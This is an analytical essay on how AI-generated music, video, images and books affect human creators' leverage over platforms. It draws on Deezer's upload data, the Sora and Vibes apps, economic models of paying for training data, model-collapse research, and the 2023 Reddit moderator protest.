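None of these effects comes near the halving of revenue that would stop the platform in the worked example, but revenue can change by much more or much less than ratings do. If two equally pleasing songs are labelled and shown side by side, a slight preference could send every play to the human one, but the same preference may not make anyone skip an AI song that comes next in a playlist. How much creators gain from audiences' preference for human work therefore depends on how the platform presents the choice and whether a rival offers a clearly human alternative.

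### Uploads and plays at Deezer

The supply of AI-generated music has grown very quickly. The figures below all come from Deezer, through its 2025 announcement and three articles: Τα Νέα's *Τα μισά νέα τραγούδια έχουν δημιουργηθεί από Α.Ι* (2026), Avopolis' *Η Deezer αποκαλύπτει ότι σχεδόν η μισή νέα μουσική στην πλατφόρμα της* and Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*.

| Month | Fully AI-generated tracks uploaded per day | Share of daily uploads |
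|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 (announced in July) | 90,000 | over 50% |

*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October the company was claiming more than half only for peak days, so growth may have slowed. Based on the table, people uploaded an estimated 90,000 other tracks a day in January 2025 and about 95,000 in April 2026. So far, AI tracks have added to other uploads rather than replacing them.

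AI tracks account for little of the listening on Deezer, however. In April 2026 they made up 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and the company classed 85 per cent of those streams as fraudulent, meaning that people had used bots to play the tracks and collect royalties. That leaves between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams as genuine listening. In November 2025, AI tracks made up about 0.5 per cent of streams and up to 70 per cent of those were fraudulent, which leaves about 0.15 per cent. The genuine share may therefore have tripled in five months or not grown at all. The April share could also be somewhat higher, because Deezer's fuller wording is "up to 85 per cent" and refers to 2025.

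Deezer removes every track it identifies as AI-generated from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music is reshaping how streaming platforms handle new* attributes AI music's low share of streams directly to this policy. Listeners can still search for an AI song, follow a link to it or bring it along from another service, but Deezer won't suggest it. The 0.15 to 0.45 per cent is therefore closer to a minimum, the listening that remains when the platform does nothing to encourage it, and doesn't show that listeners have heard machine-made music and turned it down.

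A fair comparison would be with songs by equally obscure human musicians that Deezer had also stopped recommending, and most of those would probably have hardly any listeners either. Many AI tracks were never meant to have an audience. Deezer believes they are uploaded mainly for fraud, and in July it said it would delete those directly linked to fraudulent streams, along with any that nobody had played for six months. The performance of tens of millions of mostly throwaway tracks is very weak evidence of how well a good AI song would do if a platform promoted it.

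There are signs that some AI-generated work would do well with audiences. The German broadcaster DW reported that "Walk my Walk", an AI-generated song credited to Breaking Rust, reached number one on an American chart of country downloads in November 2025. Topping a download chart probably doesn't take many buyers today, but these buyers chose to pay for the song.

Deezer also has less reason to promote AI music than the platform in the worked example. People who upload AI tracks collect royalties on genuine streams just as musicians do, so Deezer saves nothing when a subscriber switches from human-made music to AI music. A platform saves money only if it makes the music itself or buys it at a lower rate. Such a platform would be tempted to fill its playlists with AI tracks, and its listening figures might be very different from Deezer's. Among other services, Bandcamp has banned AI-generated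 music, Tidal has stopped paying for it, and Apple Music asks record labels and distributors to declare it voluntarily.

Deezer may soon provide a better measure of refusal. In October 2026 it announced a switch that will remove fully AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from a user's search results. According to the Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*, the switch will launch in December and won't cover music made with only some help from AI, which is harder to detect. If around 41 per cent of users turn it on, the survey answers will look much more credible. If only a few do, the result will be harder to interpret, because Deezer's customers rarely come across AI music and may see no need for a filter.

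### Sora and Vibes

Two American companies have tried feeds in which every video is AI-generated. OpenAI released a social app called Sora in September 2025, hoping to win some of the attention and advertising money that short videos bring to TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, according to OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). Users typed a description to get a short clip they could share, and they could appear in the clips themselves. The app topped Apple's download chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

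Interest fell almost as fast. Weekly downloads dropped from 1.39 million in mid-November to 326,800 by the end of the year, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower cited in *After the Wave* (Xin, Zhang and Liang, 2026). The same firm found that users spent about 13 minutes a day on Sora, compared with roughly 90 on TikTok. Sora's users peaked at about one million, then fell to around 500,000, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. It set 26 April as the last day for the app and 24 September for the service that let other companies' software use the model, as *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* records.

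People lost interest in Sora before it closed, which is evidence against an all-AI feed. The closure itself is much weaker evidence, because OpenAI had other reasons for it. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* stresses the shortage of computing power, which every leading AI company needed for research and its main products. A week earlier, the head of OpenAI's applications business had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. The company was also preparing to go public, and Sora had drawn complaints about copyright and fake videos of dead celebrities.

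OpenAI's own restrictions may also have caused some of the decline. Access was mostly by invitation. Within three days of launching the new version, OpenAI banned the use of copyrighted characters without the owners' permission, and it later tightened the rules further. Xin and colleagues think the restrictions made the videos worse and drove people away. Sora is also at a disadvantage in a comparison with TikTok, which had years to build an audience and learn its habits.

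The *Wall Street Journal* put Sora's costs at about $1 million a day, or $1 to $2 for each user. Over six months that comes to roughly $180 million, against revenue that Forbes estimated at $2.1 million. (Forbes also estimated operating costs of more than $5 billion, which is hard to reconcile with $1 million a day.) The worked example assumed that AI content would cost 5 per cent of revenue, but Sora's costs were more than 80 times its revenue. At that ratio, it would have failed even if users had liked its videos. AI-generated songs and text are far cheaper to make, so Sora's losses can't be generalised to them.

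Sora had human creators, too. People thought up the videos, appeared in them and decided which ones to share, while the software replaced the camera, the set and the editing. In a feed with no human creators, a system would also choose the subjects, and Sora's rise and fall don't show how people would respond to such a feed.

Meta's equivalent, Vibes, has lasted longer. It started in September 2025 as a feed inside the Meta AI app. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that the app's daily users rose to 2.7 million in the following weeks (Çelebi, 2025, *Meta AI app surges past 2.7 million daily users*). That number includes people who opened the app to use the chatbot or Meta's smart glasses.

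In February 2026 Meta began testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico. It reported "strong early traction" but gave no usage numbers (Kumari, 2026, *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*). Meta did report that people generated three times as much content in the Meta AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App* calls this comparison misleading because a year earlier the app had no Vibes feed and no simple way to make such videos.

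Vibes was still available in May 2026, when the Meta AI page in Apple's App Store invited people to make AI videos starring themselves and their friends. In August, Creative Bloq's *Forget Instagram, Meta's new social media app swaps photos and reels* listed it among several experimental apps from Meta. Without figures for viewing time, its survival mainly shows that Meta can afford to keep it. But Meta has revealed that people send many of the videos directly to friends, so part of the appeal may lie in who made the clip and for whom, which a library of anonymous AI videos couldn't offer.

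### Which creators the preference protects

Attachment to a person may matter in music too. Lanternier told Reuters that listeners who like an AI-generated song will replay it like any other. "But there is much less attachment to AI artists," he added. He gave no measurements, and his company has an interest in human musicians, but his claim about replays doesn't serve that interest, so it is easier to believe. The 2026 survey also suggests that attachment matters. In it, 54 per cent of respondents said it would be unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45 per cent would accept that artist using AI to produce, mix or master a track.

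If people care mostly about particular artists, their preference will protect famous creators far better than unknown ones. Suppose a platform earns 100 in revenue, 60 from well-known musicians and 40 from anonymous background music. It pays out 55 per cent of both and keeps 45. It then replaces only the background music with AI-generated music, at a cost of 2, and loses a tenth of the background revenue. Total revenue falls to 96 and payments to the musicians stay at 33, so the platform keeps 61.

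If the stars then left and took all their listeners' spending with them, the platform would keep 34, so its dependence on the stars would be about 44 per cent. Its dependence on the musicians who used to make the background music would be zero. Audience demand for human work would have kept the stars necessary but not these musicians, and the platform would have little reason to disclose which songs in the sleep playlist were performed by humans.

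## Can a platform need creators whose work no longer sells?

A platform may need creators both for work that sells and for training data, the examples from which an AI system learns. A musician who loses her place on a sleep playlist to an AI may still be useful to the platform, because the AI has to learn from somebody's recordings. If the platform still needed that data, she might keep some bargaining power after losing her listeners.

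Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, use an economic model to work out when a platform could need creators whose work no longer sells. Their main finding is that making a platform pay creators for training data can cause them to lose the sales they still have, which is awkward for anyone who campaigns for such payments. The model describes a marketplace that sells individual works. The closest real examples are Shutterstock and Adobe Stock, where a customer can buy a photographer's picture or have an AI trained on the photographers' pictures make one to order.

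### Two creators and one AI

The model has two creators, one better than the other, who stand at opposite ends of a line of length 1. The line represents style, and consumers are spread evenly along it according to taste. A consumer at distance *x* from the weaker creator is at distance 1 − *x* from the stronger one. The platform sets one price, *P*, for both creators' work and another, *A*, for AI work. The three options are then worth the following to the consumer:

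weaker creator's work = its quality − *P* − *x*

stronger creator's work = its quality − *P* − (1 − *x*)

AI work = AI quality − *A* − effort

Each consumer picks the most valuable option, or buys nothing if all three are worth less than zero. Effort is the trouble of getting the AI to make what the consumer wants. It is zero if the platform has trained the AI on both creators' work. With only one creator's work, it equals the consumer's distance from that creator, and with neither it is 1. The data also affects quality:

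AI quality = base quality + ½ × weaker creator's quality + ½ × stronger creator's quality

A creator who leaves takes her data with her, so her term drops out of the formula for AI quality. Suppose the base quality is 0.8, the stronger creator's quality is 0.8 and the weaker one's is 0.6. With both creators' data, AI quality is 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.5. If the weaker creator leaves, it falls to 1.2.

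The return of effort does even more damage, because a consumer who shares the departed creator's taste now faces an effort of 1. AI work is therefore worth only 0.2 to that consumer before any payment.

### What payment changes

Suppose a platform has 100 consumers and creators receive 55 per cent of the revenue from their own sales, as on YouTube's long videos. Staying on the platform costs the weaker creator 4.4 and the stronger one 5.9, because better work costs more to maintain. These illustrative numbers fall within the limits Luo and colleagues set.

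If the platform doesn't pay for data, it keeps all the revenue from AI work. It charges 1.50 for each AI work, the most anyone will pay, but keeps only 0.18 when a creator sells something for 0.40, so it would like to price the creators out of the market. But at 0.40 the weaker creator sells to 20 people and earns exactly the 4.4 she needs. If the platform charged any more, she would lose too many customers, leave and take her data with her. The platform therefore protects her sales to keep her data.

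Now suppose the platform must also give the creators 55 per cent of AI revenue, divided equally between those who contribute data. The weaker creator no longer needs customers, because her share of AI revenue more than covers her costs. The platform can raise the price of creators' work until nobody buys it, and both creators will still stay.

| Per 100 consumers | No payment for data | Payment for data |
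|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.40 | 0.80 or more |
| Price of AI work | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Sales by the weaker creator | 20 | 0 |
| Sales by the stronger creator | 40 | 0 |
| Sales of AI work | 40 | 100 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | 0 | 36.9 |
| Stronger creator's income after costs | 2.9 | 35.4 |
| Platform's profit | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Consumers' gain over buying nothing | 10 | 0 |

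The AI's quality and cost are the same in both columns, so changes in them don't explain why it displaces the creators. Only the platform's reason for protecting their sales has changed. Under payment, the weaker creator loses all her sales at any base quality. With these two creators, the stronger one keeps some customers only if the base quality is below 0.1, and even at zero she would keep 5 of the 100.

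Luo and colleagues prove that in the model, payment always leaves both creators better off and consumers worse off. Consumers lose because the creators' work was the only thing on sale for less than consumers were willing to pay. The total gain still rises, in this example from about 84 to 140, because consumers get work that better suits their tastes. The platform and the creators collect all of that benefit.

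The platform may gain or lose from paying. In the example it loses a little, so it would pay only if a law required it to. If staying cost the weaker creator 4.6 instead of 4.4, the platform would gain by paying voluntarily, because keeping her through sales would be too expensive.

The platform's dependence on the weaker creator, in the sense used earlier, is nearly the same in both columns. If she left, the platform would do best to pay the stronger creator for her data and sell AI work at 0.60 to the 60 consumers closest to the stronger creator's style. It would then keep 16.2, about three-quarters less than in either column. The platform therefore needs the weaker creator about as much after her last sale as before, but it can now satisfy her with money alone, whereas before it also had to leave her an audience.

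### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the platform's AI can't earn anything without the platform's own creators. Luo and colleagues justify this by noting that consumers can already use general-purpose AI elsewhere, so a platform has to offer something better. In the model, the assumption holds only if base quality is no more than 1. Above that, AI work would be worth something to every consumer even at the maximum effort, and the platform could sell it after both creators had left.

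The example's 0.8 is not far below that limit, and base models are improving quickly. The model also fixes the value of outside AI at zero, even as the platform's base model improves. In practice, rivals would probably have access to similar base models, which would limit what the platform could charge for AI work and therefore the revenue it could share.

Another assumption is that the platform loses a creator's data when she leaves. Luo and colleagues say this fits best when training licences have to be renewed or when creators keep producing new work. If a platform has permanent rights to everything a creator has uploaded, it loses only her future work when she leaves. It would then have less reason to protect her sales, with or without payment.

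With only two creators, each is also nearly irreplaceable. If a thousand creators had each supplied an equal share of the 0.7 that the data adds to AI quality, losing one would lower quality by 0.0007. The largest platforms have far more than a thousand creators.

The result is less sensitive to how easily people can steer the AI. When Luo and colleagues add some steering effort that no training data removes, payment still displaces the weaker creator unless that effort is large. In the example, the stronger creator would start selling again once the effort exceeded 0.7, and the weaker one once it exceeded about 1.04, which is more than the distance between the two creators' styles.

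Most music and video platforms don't set a price for each work, so they couldn't price creators out this way. They could get much the same result through recommendations, by showing a creator's work to just enough people to keep her uploading, or to nobody if a data payment would keep her uploading anyway. This goes beyond the model, but a recommendation system could target creators more precisely than a single price for everyone.

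### When AI work misses part of the audience

Luo and colleagues assume that a well-supplied AI can suit every taste, but Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, assumes that it cannot. In this model, creators use the AI themselves, and the platform cannot tell which work they made with it. A creator can either make something by hand, at a cost, that matches her own taste, or generate something with the AI at no cost but without control over which tastes it suits.

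The AI's output is distributed differently from the audience's tastes, so if many creators use it, some niches get too many works and others too few. The platform loses revenue because another work in a crowded niche attracts few extra likes. In Chaimanowong's worked example, the number of likes in a niche is proportional to the square root of the product of the number of consumers and the number of works.

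Suppose half the audience prefers one style and half another, but 85 per cent of what the AI makes is in the first style. If every creator uses the AI, likes and revenue are about 7 per cent below their maximum. Chaimanowong finds that the platform should then pay a bonus on every work that earns above a certain amount. The bonus makes it worthwhile to produce handmade work in the neglected style, and the platform can pay it without detecting AI.

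If 80 per cent of the AI's work is in the first style, the loss is about 5 per cent, and fixing the problem would cost more than it saved. The platform does best by paying nothing and letting every creator use AI. So a fairly modest improvement in the AI is enough to remove the platform's reason to pay for human work, even though the audience is still somewhat badly served.

Chaimanowong also ran simulations with a small image-style generator that had learned from too few examples. A bonus raised the platform's profit by 3 per cent, from 0.781 to 0.806. Revenue rose by 10 per cent, but the bonus used up most of the increase. A more generous scheme was best for the audience and raised revenue further, but it reduced profit to 0.789.

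Over ten rounds, with each new AI learning from the platform's content in the previous round, total profit was 7.602 without a bonus and 8.191 with the best bonus scheme tested. By the last round without a bonus, most of the work fell midway between the audience's two main tastes, where almost nobody wanted it. However, the simulated platform kept 90 per cent of revenue, while Chaimanowong puts the usual share at 30 to 45 per cent. The proof that no other kind of payment would do better doesn't extend to shares as high as 90 per cent either, so the simulations are better evidence that the effect is possible than of its size.

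Payment has opposite effects in the two models because the platforms pay for different things. Luo and colleagues' platform pays for data whether or not anyone wants to buy the creator's work, so it can keep a creator on the platform without giving her customers. Chaimanowong's platform pays only for work that has found an audience, which keeps more people making it by hand. Creators who want listeners as well as money should therefore be wary of payment that doesn't depend on having an audience.

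### Does AI need new human work?

The decline over Chaimanowong's ten rounds is an example of model collapse, in which AI systems get worse as they learn from the output of earlier ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations if each generation gets too little new human data. If this happened in practice, platforms would keep needing human work, whether or not it sold.

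The theory leaves some doubt about how much human work would be enough. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic (AI-made) data can stop a model from improving. The survey calls this "model collapse", but it also uses the term for forgetting rare cases and for getting steadily worse until the model is useless. A model that has stopped improving may still make saleable songs. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) accepts that enough human data prevents collapse, but argues that the amount required is larger than earlier work implied and that adding a small fixed proportion is not enough.

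Experiments with text suggest that training on a mixture of human and synthetic data can work better than training on human data alone. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models and found that, with large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third AI-rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. When used alone, rephrased text was no faster than web text, and AI-written textbooks gave worse results. The synthetic text therefore couldn't replace everything the human text contributed, although rephrased text is itself a reworking of human writing.

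Synthetic data may also have uneven effects. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a language model trained on accumulated synthetic data tended to get better at what it already did well and worse at what it did badly. If the same applied to music, AI would probably get worse at minor genres first, and a platform would most need data from the musicians who work in them.

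Several developers work to keep AI-generated pictures out of their training data. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) says that even a small fraction of AI images in the training data gives the results a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) excludes images from other AI models because they risk introducing distorted text, bias and invented details. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) describes a classifier that removes likely AI images because hidden flaws in them may limit how good the new model can become. The developers' caution is more persuasive than a general warning because they have a direct interest in getting the decision right.

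Other developers deliberately train on AI images. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), training on the output of leading commercial models is rapidly becoming the dominant approach. *Z-Image* (2025), which describes a model trained only on real-world data, calls this a shortcut common among academic researchers with small budgets. But the commercial models had to learn from something, so the shortcut probably just moves the need for human pictures to another company.

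None of this shows that a platform needs its current creators. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers started with about 5 billion images from public collections and kept 3 billion after removing duplicates and AI-made pictures. Combined with a language model that plans the layout, it came second to OpenAI's GPT Image 2 when people compared posters, infographics and screen designs. Its developers needed existing pictures made by people, but no new ones. Another AI wrote most of the captions used in training.

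A platform that keeps its archive can similarly go on training each new AI on old human work, which Chaimanowong's simulated platform never did. The archive would eventually go out of date, since it couldn't contain styles invented after it closed. It is unclear how much new work a platform would need to stay current, and a few people might supply it. The evidence also comes from pictures and text, and music or video could turn out differently. So far, the evidence for a lasting need for human work is much stronger than the evidence for a lasting need for new human work.

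### Leverage without listeners

When a creator who supplies only data leaves a platform, she takes no followers or spending with her, as a seller might. The AI already trained on her recordings still works, and if the platform has permanent rights to them, it can use them to train the next one. Her departure matters to the platform only if it needs her future work or loses the right to use her past work.

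She may also be unable to withhold her data without leaving the platform. Luo and colleagues name Reddit and Meta as companies that make AI training a condition of using their services. Under such terms, a musician has to give up her few remaining listeners to keep her recordings out of the training data.

The generous payments in the example depend on a similar detail. Luo and colleagues give creators the same share of AI revenue as of their own sales, so the two creators together receive 82.5. If the platform could choose a separate rate for data, about 12, still divided equally, would cover both creators' costs. They would have no sales to fall back on, so they would have to accept it unless a rival platform offered more. (A company that sold its archive to outside AI developers would have the same reason to pay as little as it could.)

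Creators could recover some of this leverage by acting together. Thousands of musicians could license their work under a common licence that expired every few years, and threaten to remove a large part of a platform's training data each time it expired. They would then be a constituency in the sense used earlier, even if nobody played their songs. But they would have to agree on the licence before the platform acquired permanent rights to their work.

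## What can creators do for culture that audience choice cannot?

Suppose a platform can replace its creators but not its audience. Listeners still decide which songs to replay, and the platform loses money if they leave. But they can only choose among songs that exist, and until now human creators have decided which songs to make. Creators have also been able to turn down requests, make things nobody requested and stop work as a group. It isn't obvious that an audience could take over any of this.

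### Variation and selection

In theories of cultural evolution, variation is the appearance of new versions of a song, belief or custom, and selection is the process by which some versions spread and others die out. Audiences mostly select, and creators mostly supply the variation. Kulveit and colleagues use a theory of this kind when they describe ideas and practices as "cultural variants" that compete to spread. They also list making content, along with criticism and education, as a way people deliberately steer culture.

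Careful selection can't make up for poor variation. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, show how the two interact by comparing works of the same rank, such as the 100th best, before and after a flood of new releases. Suppose the appeal of works follows a bell curve. Among 1,000 works, the 100th best is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. Among 5,000 works from the same curve, it is 2.05 above, so the audience has better work to choose from. But if the 5,000 are AI works with the same average appeal and half the variation, the 100th best is only 1.03 of the original standard deviations above the average, which is worse than the 100th best of the original 1,000.

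### Does AI make work more alike?

Most research on this question measures how similar works are, which is not quite the same as how much their appeal varies. The usual starting point is an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which some people wrote stories with help from AI. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the assisted stories were rated more creative and enjoyable but resembled each other more than unassisted ones. The review calls this a social dilemma because each writer gains from the help while the collection becomes less original. *Epitome* (2025) repeated the experiment in Chinese and found that the assisted stories were 9 to 11 per cent more similar than those in the control group.

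A reader might not notice a difference of that size, but other experiments have found much larger ones. Lee and Chung asked people to produce creative ideas, including designs for a toy, with or without ChatGPT. The toys were the most extreme case: a 2025 reanalysis described in *AI and jobs* found that only 6 per cent of the ChatGPT ideas were unlike any other idea in the set, compared with all of the human ones. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that in three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

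In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) studied what happens as more people use the same AI. They collected 800 very short stories and 800 scientific hypotheses. Some people worked alone, some edited an AI draft, and some had the AI finish their own draft. The AI also produced a set of answers by itself, to represent users who copy what it gives them.

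In one task, people and an AI had to explain why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People suggested that an artist was erasing an illusion, a huge cloud was passing, or aliens were draining the stars' energy. The AI's explanations were a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of dark-matter-like organisms, and a living wave of dark matter.

Human raters generally gave higher marks to work made with AI, and the highest to answers the AI wrote alone. Variety generally fell as the share of AI users rose, and it fell fastest when those users copied. Work that people and the AI produced together was more varied than the AI's own answers but less so than the work of people alone.

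Nguyen and colleagues define variety as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share *x* of people use AI, then

variety = (1 − *x*)² × *H* + *x*² × *M* + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *B*

where *H* is the average difference between two human works, *M* is the difference between two works made with AI, and *B* is the difference between one of each. The terms multiplying *H*, *M* and *B* are the chances of picking each kind of pair.

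Suppose, for illustration, that *H* is 0.5, *M* is 0.3 and *B* is 0.6, so that AI works resemble each other but differ from human ones. Variety then rises from 0.5 to 0.525 when a quarter of people use AI, returns to 0.5 when half do, and falls to 0.3 when everyone does. A platform could therefore add a lot of AI work without reducing variety, and still lose much of that variety by removing the remaining human work.

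This may help explain why the best evidence from a real market points in the opposite direction from the experiments. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large stock-image platform that began accepting labelled AI images in December 2022. The platform still banned them in many markets because of legal concerns about brand names, so Goldberg and Lam could compare changes in the markets that admitted AI with changes in those that didn't. AI increased the variety of images by 28 to 35 per cent and total sales by 39 per cent. The number of active artists rose by 88 per cent, even though about 23 per cent of those working without AI left.

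Human images remained in that collection, and the newcomers who used AI still decided what to make. If the platform generated everything with one system, it would lose both sources of variety. It could recover some of that variety by using several systems. Nguyen and colleagues found that mixing AI models reduces the loss, as does letting people develop ideas with the AI in smaller steps. Newer models also produce more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's.

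### Audiences that creators neglected

Some audiences have never had much to choose from, because too few people share their tastes. In *The Tyranny of the Market*, Waldfogel argues that this happens when a product has high fixed costs (costs that stay the same however many people use it) and different groups want different things. A business can then afford to serve only the larger groups. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school magazine, he found that in American cities with larger black populations, a larger share of black residents listened to the radio. The number of white residents didn't affect that share. But a larger white population made black residents less likely to subscribe to a newspaper, because a city's one major paper catered to white readers.

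Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, estimated the size of this bias in radio. They found that a planner would choose the existing mix of stations only by giving a white listener's benefit two to three times the weight of a black listener's, and a non-Hispanic listener's 1.5 to 2 times the weight of a Hispanic listener's.

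Cheap production could change this a great deal. A programme that costs 10,000 to make and earns 0.50 per listener needs 20,000 listeners to break even. If AI reduces the cost to 100, the programme needs only 200. A minority-language community of 5,000 people would get no programmes at the old cost, but at the new one it could support 25 with 200 listeners each. Waldfogel names cheaper customisation as a remedy. A critic at the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that markets already encourage businesses to find such savings, citing cable television, which made room for channels about history and politics.

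Goldberg and Lam's results support this argument, since production and sales grew proportionally more in small markets than in large ones. But production in those small markets also shifted almost completely to AI. Audiences with unusual tastes may therefore gain the most from cheap work and be the first to lose their human creators.

Books have changed less than the number of new titles suggests. Amazon's monthly e-book releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. In January 2026 Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually increase the benefit readers get from books by a quarter to a half. A later version put the gain in 2025 at 7 per cent, and the latest, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), calls it modest. The first figure is a long-run estimate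 and needn't match the gain in one year, but the change in emphasis is still a reason to treat it cautiously.

In the latest version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel find that more than half of the books released in 2025 contain AI-generated text, and that those books have fewer readers than others. The extra releases mainly increased the number of books with a modest readership. Because they measure readership largely by counting ratings, a book that 200 people loved would look much like one that 200 people disliked. This makes it hard to tell whether AI is serving the neglected audiences that Waldfogel wrote about, although they also found lower average star ratings for the books with AI-generated text.

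They also found that authors who were active before the surge in AI books published more than before, including at least as many books made without AI. Krass, writing for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes other research in which AI books took revenue and top rankings from other books because there were so many of them. Both findings may be right, since authors can write as much as ever and earn less from it. The same research found that, among the 50 top-selling books, those with a lot of AI text drew about 45 per cent of their whole text from rare expressions found in existing books, which suggests that a new title doesn't always add new variation.

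### Work that nobody asked for

Somebody has to make the first example of a new kind of work before audiences can ask for more of it. In Reimers and Waldfogel's account, people write a book when they expect the benefits to exceed the cost, and the benefits include "whatever other gratifications" come from writing it. Suppose a novel takes time worth 1,000 to its author and earns 300. She will still write it if the satisfaction is worth more than 700 to her, but a company interested only in profit would not commission it.

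A writer's reasons for writing matter to audiences because some of the books people write for their own satisfaction will turn out to be what readers wanted. It is hard to know in advance which works will succeed, a point for which Reimers and Waldfogel cite Caves's *Creative Industries* (2000).

AI could take over part of this role. If it can produce a similar novel for 50, a company that expects to earn 300 has a reason to publish it even if nobody there loves literature. A platform could generate thousands of strange works, show each to a few people and promote the ones they liked. However, each test replaces a safer work in someone's feed, so a platform that ranks work by engagement may not run many. A platform also has no commercial reason to produce some works, however little they cost, such as a documentary about its own misconduct. A human filmmaker might make that documentary and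 take it elsewhere if the platform refused to show it.

Many authors act on motives other than convenience. Reimers and Waldfogel cite a 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, in which 48 per cent neither used AI nor planned to, while 45 per cent already used it in their work. Of those not using it, more than three-quarters considered its use unethical. They were declining a tool rather than refusing an employer's order, but the decision puts an author at a disadvantage against competitors who publish faster.

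Creators' commitment to quality can also weaken when the tools change. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with professional illustrators. AI helped them improve a picture quickly at first, but further effort brought much smaller improvements. Many accepted a worse final picture to save time. A platform could therefore keep its human creators but lose some of the care they put into their work.

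### The Reddit protest

In 2023 thousands of volunteer moderators tried to pressure Reddit, a discussion site, by closing the forums they ran. Moderators set a forum's rules and decide which posts stay up. They are creators only in a loose sense, but Reddit relied heavily on their work, and a forum's content depended on their judgement.

The dispute was about access to Reddit's data. Outside developers had built free apps for reading and moderating the site, and Reddit decided to charge heavy users of the data 24 cents per 1,000 requests from 1 July. The developer of Apollo, one of the most popular apps, estimated that he would owe about $20 million a year. The protesters wanted Reddit to lower the charges so that such apps could survive. Grantham-Philips (2023) reported in *Despite widespread user protest, Reddit CEO says company is 'not negotiating'* that nearly 9,000 of more than 100,000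 active forums shut out the public or restricted posting in the week of 12 June. That Friday, more than 4,000 were still taking part, including some with tens of millions of subscribers.

Reddit conceded nothing on price. It let moderation tools keep their free access and exempted some non-commercial apps for disabled users, but it had announced both exceptions before the blackout began. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the closed forums would eventually reopen, with new moderators if necessary. Reddit did replace some moderators, and Apollo shut down at the end of June. The moderators of r/Art, the site's largest art forum, reopened it after a similar threat but for a while accepted only pictures of the comedian John Oliver.

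A few moderators could nevertheless close a forum to everyone at once, whereas millions of readers would each have had to decide to stay away. The site's traffic fell, and the closures contributed to an outage. But Reddit controlled the setting the moderators used. In October 2024 the company began requiring them to get its approval before making a public forum private, as The Express Tribune's *Reddit's new restrictions limit subreddits’ ability to protest* (2024) reported. The same rule covers labelling a forum as adult, which had let protesters keep advertisements off it, according to Engadget's *Reddit policy changes make sitewide protests nearly impossible*. Engadget also noted that Reddit would reportedly earn about $60 million a year from a deal to license posts for AI training, and that the people who wrote the posts would get none of it.

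Reddit has since gone further by setting 13 November 2026 as the end date for its RSS feeds, which let people follow forums through other software. It blamed AI companies and others that copy its data in bulk. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* that Reddit told users of the feeds "there is no replacement". According to an announcement quoted by Heer (2026) in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, remaining public access for outside apps will end in March 2027, and developers are expected to move to Reddit's own platform.

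Reddit needed moderators as a group, but their protest failed because the company could replace those who resisted and most forums stayed open. Hollywood's screenwriters held out much longer, for 148 days, and the studios couldn't simply resume work on scripts without them.

### If platforms answered only to audiences

Of the things creators contribute to culture, variety has the best chance of surviving on a platform filled by AI. Audiences can now type a request and get a song or a story, so they have some influence over what gets made as well as what succeeds. Platforms would have a reason to serve neglected tastes wherever a small audience could cover the cost. But a platform can keep its audience happy while its range narrows, since people can't easily miss kinds of work they have never seen. The platform would invest in variety only if that kept people watching or paying.

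People would also keep making things for their own satisfaction, but they might have little influence on everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal within modern states even though modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people. A platform could similarly host millions of human-made works and recommend almost none of them.

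If AI filled a platform, creators' power to refuse to make something would mostly disappear. Viewers can turn off a faked disaster video, but only after a system has made it and shown it to them, and those who enjoy it have no reason to turn it off. The company's engineers could still refuse, but that depends on how the company treats its staff rather than how it treats its audience.

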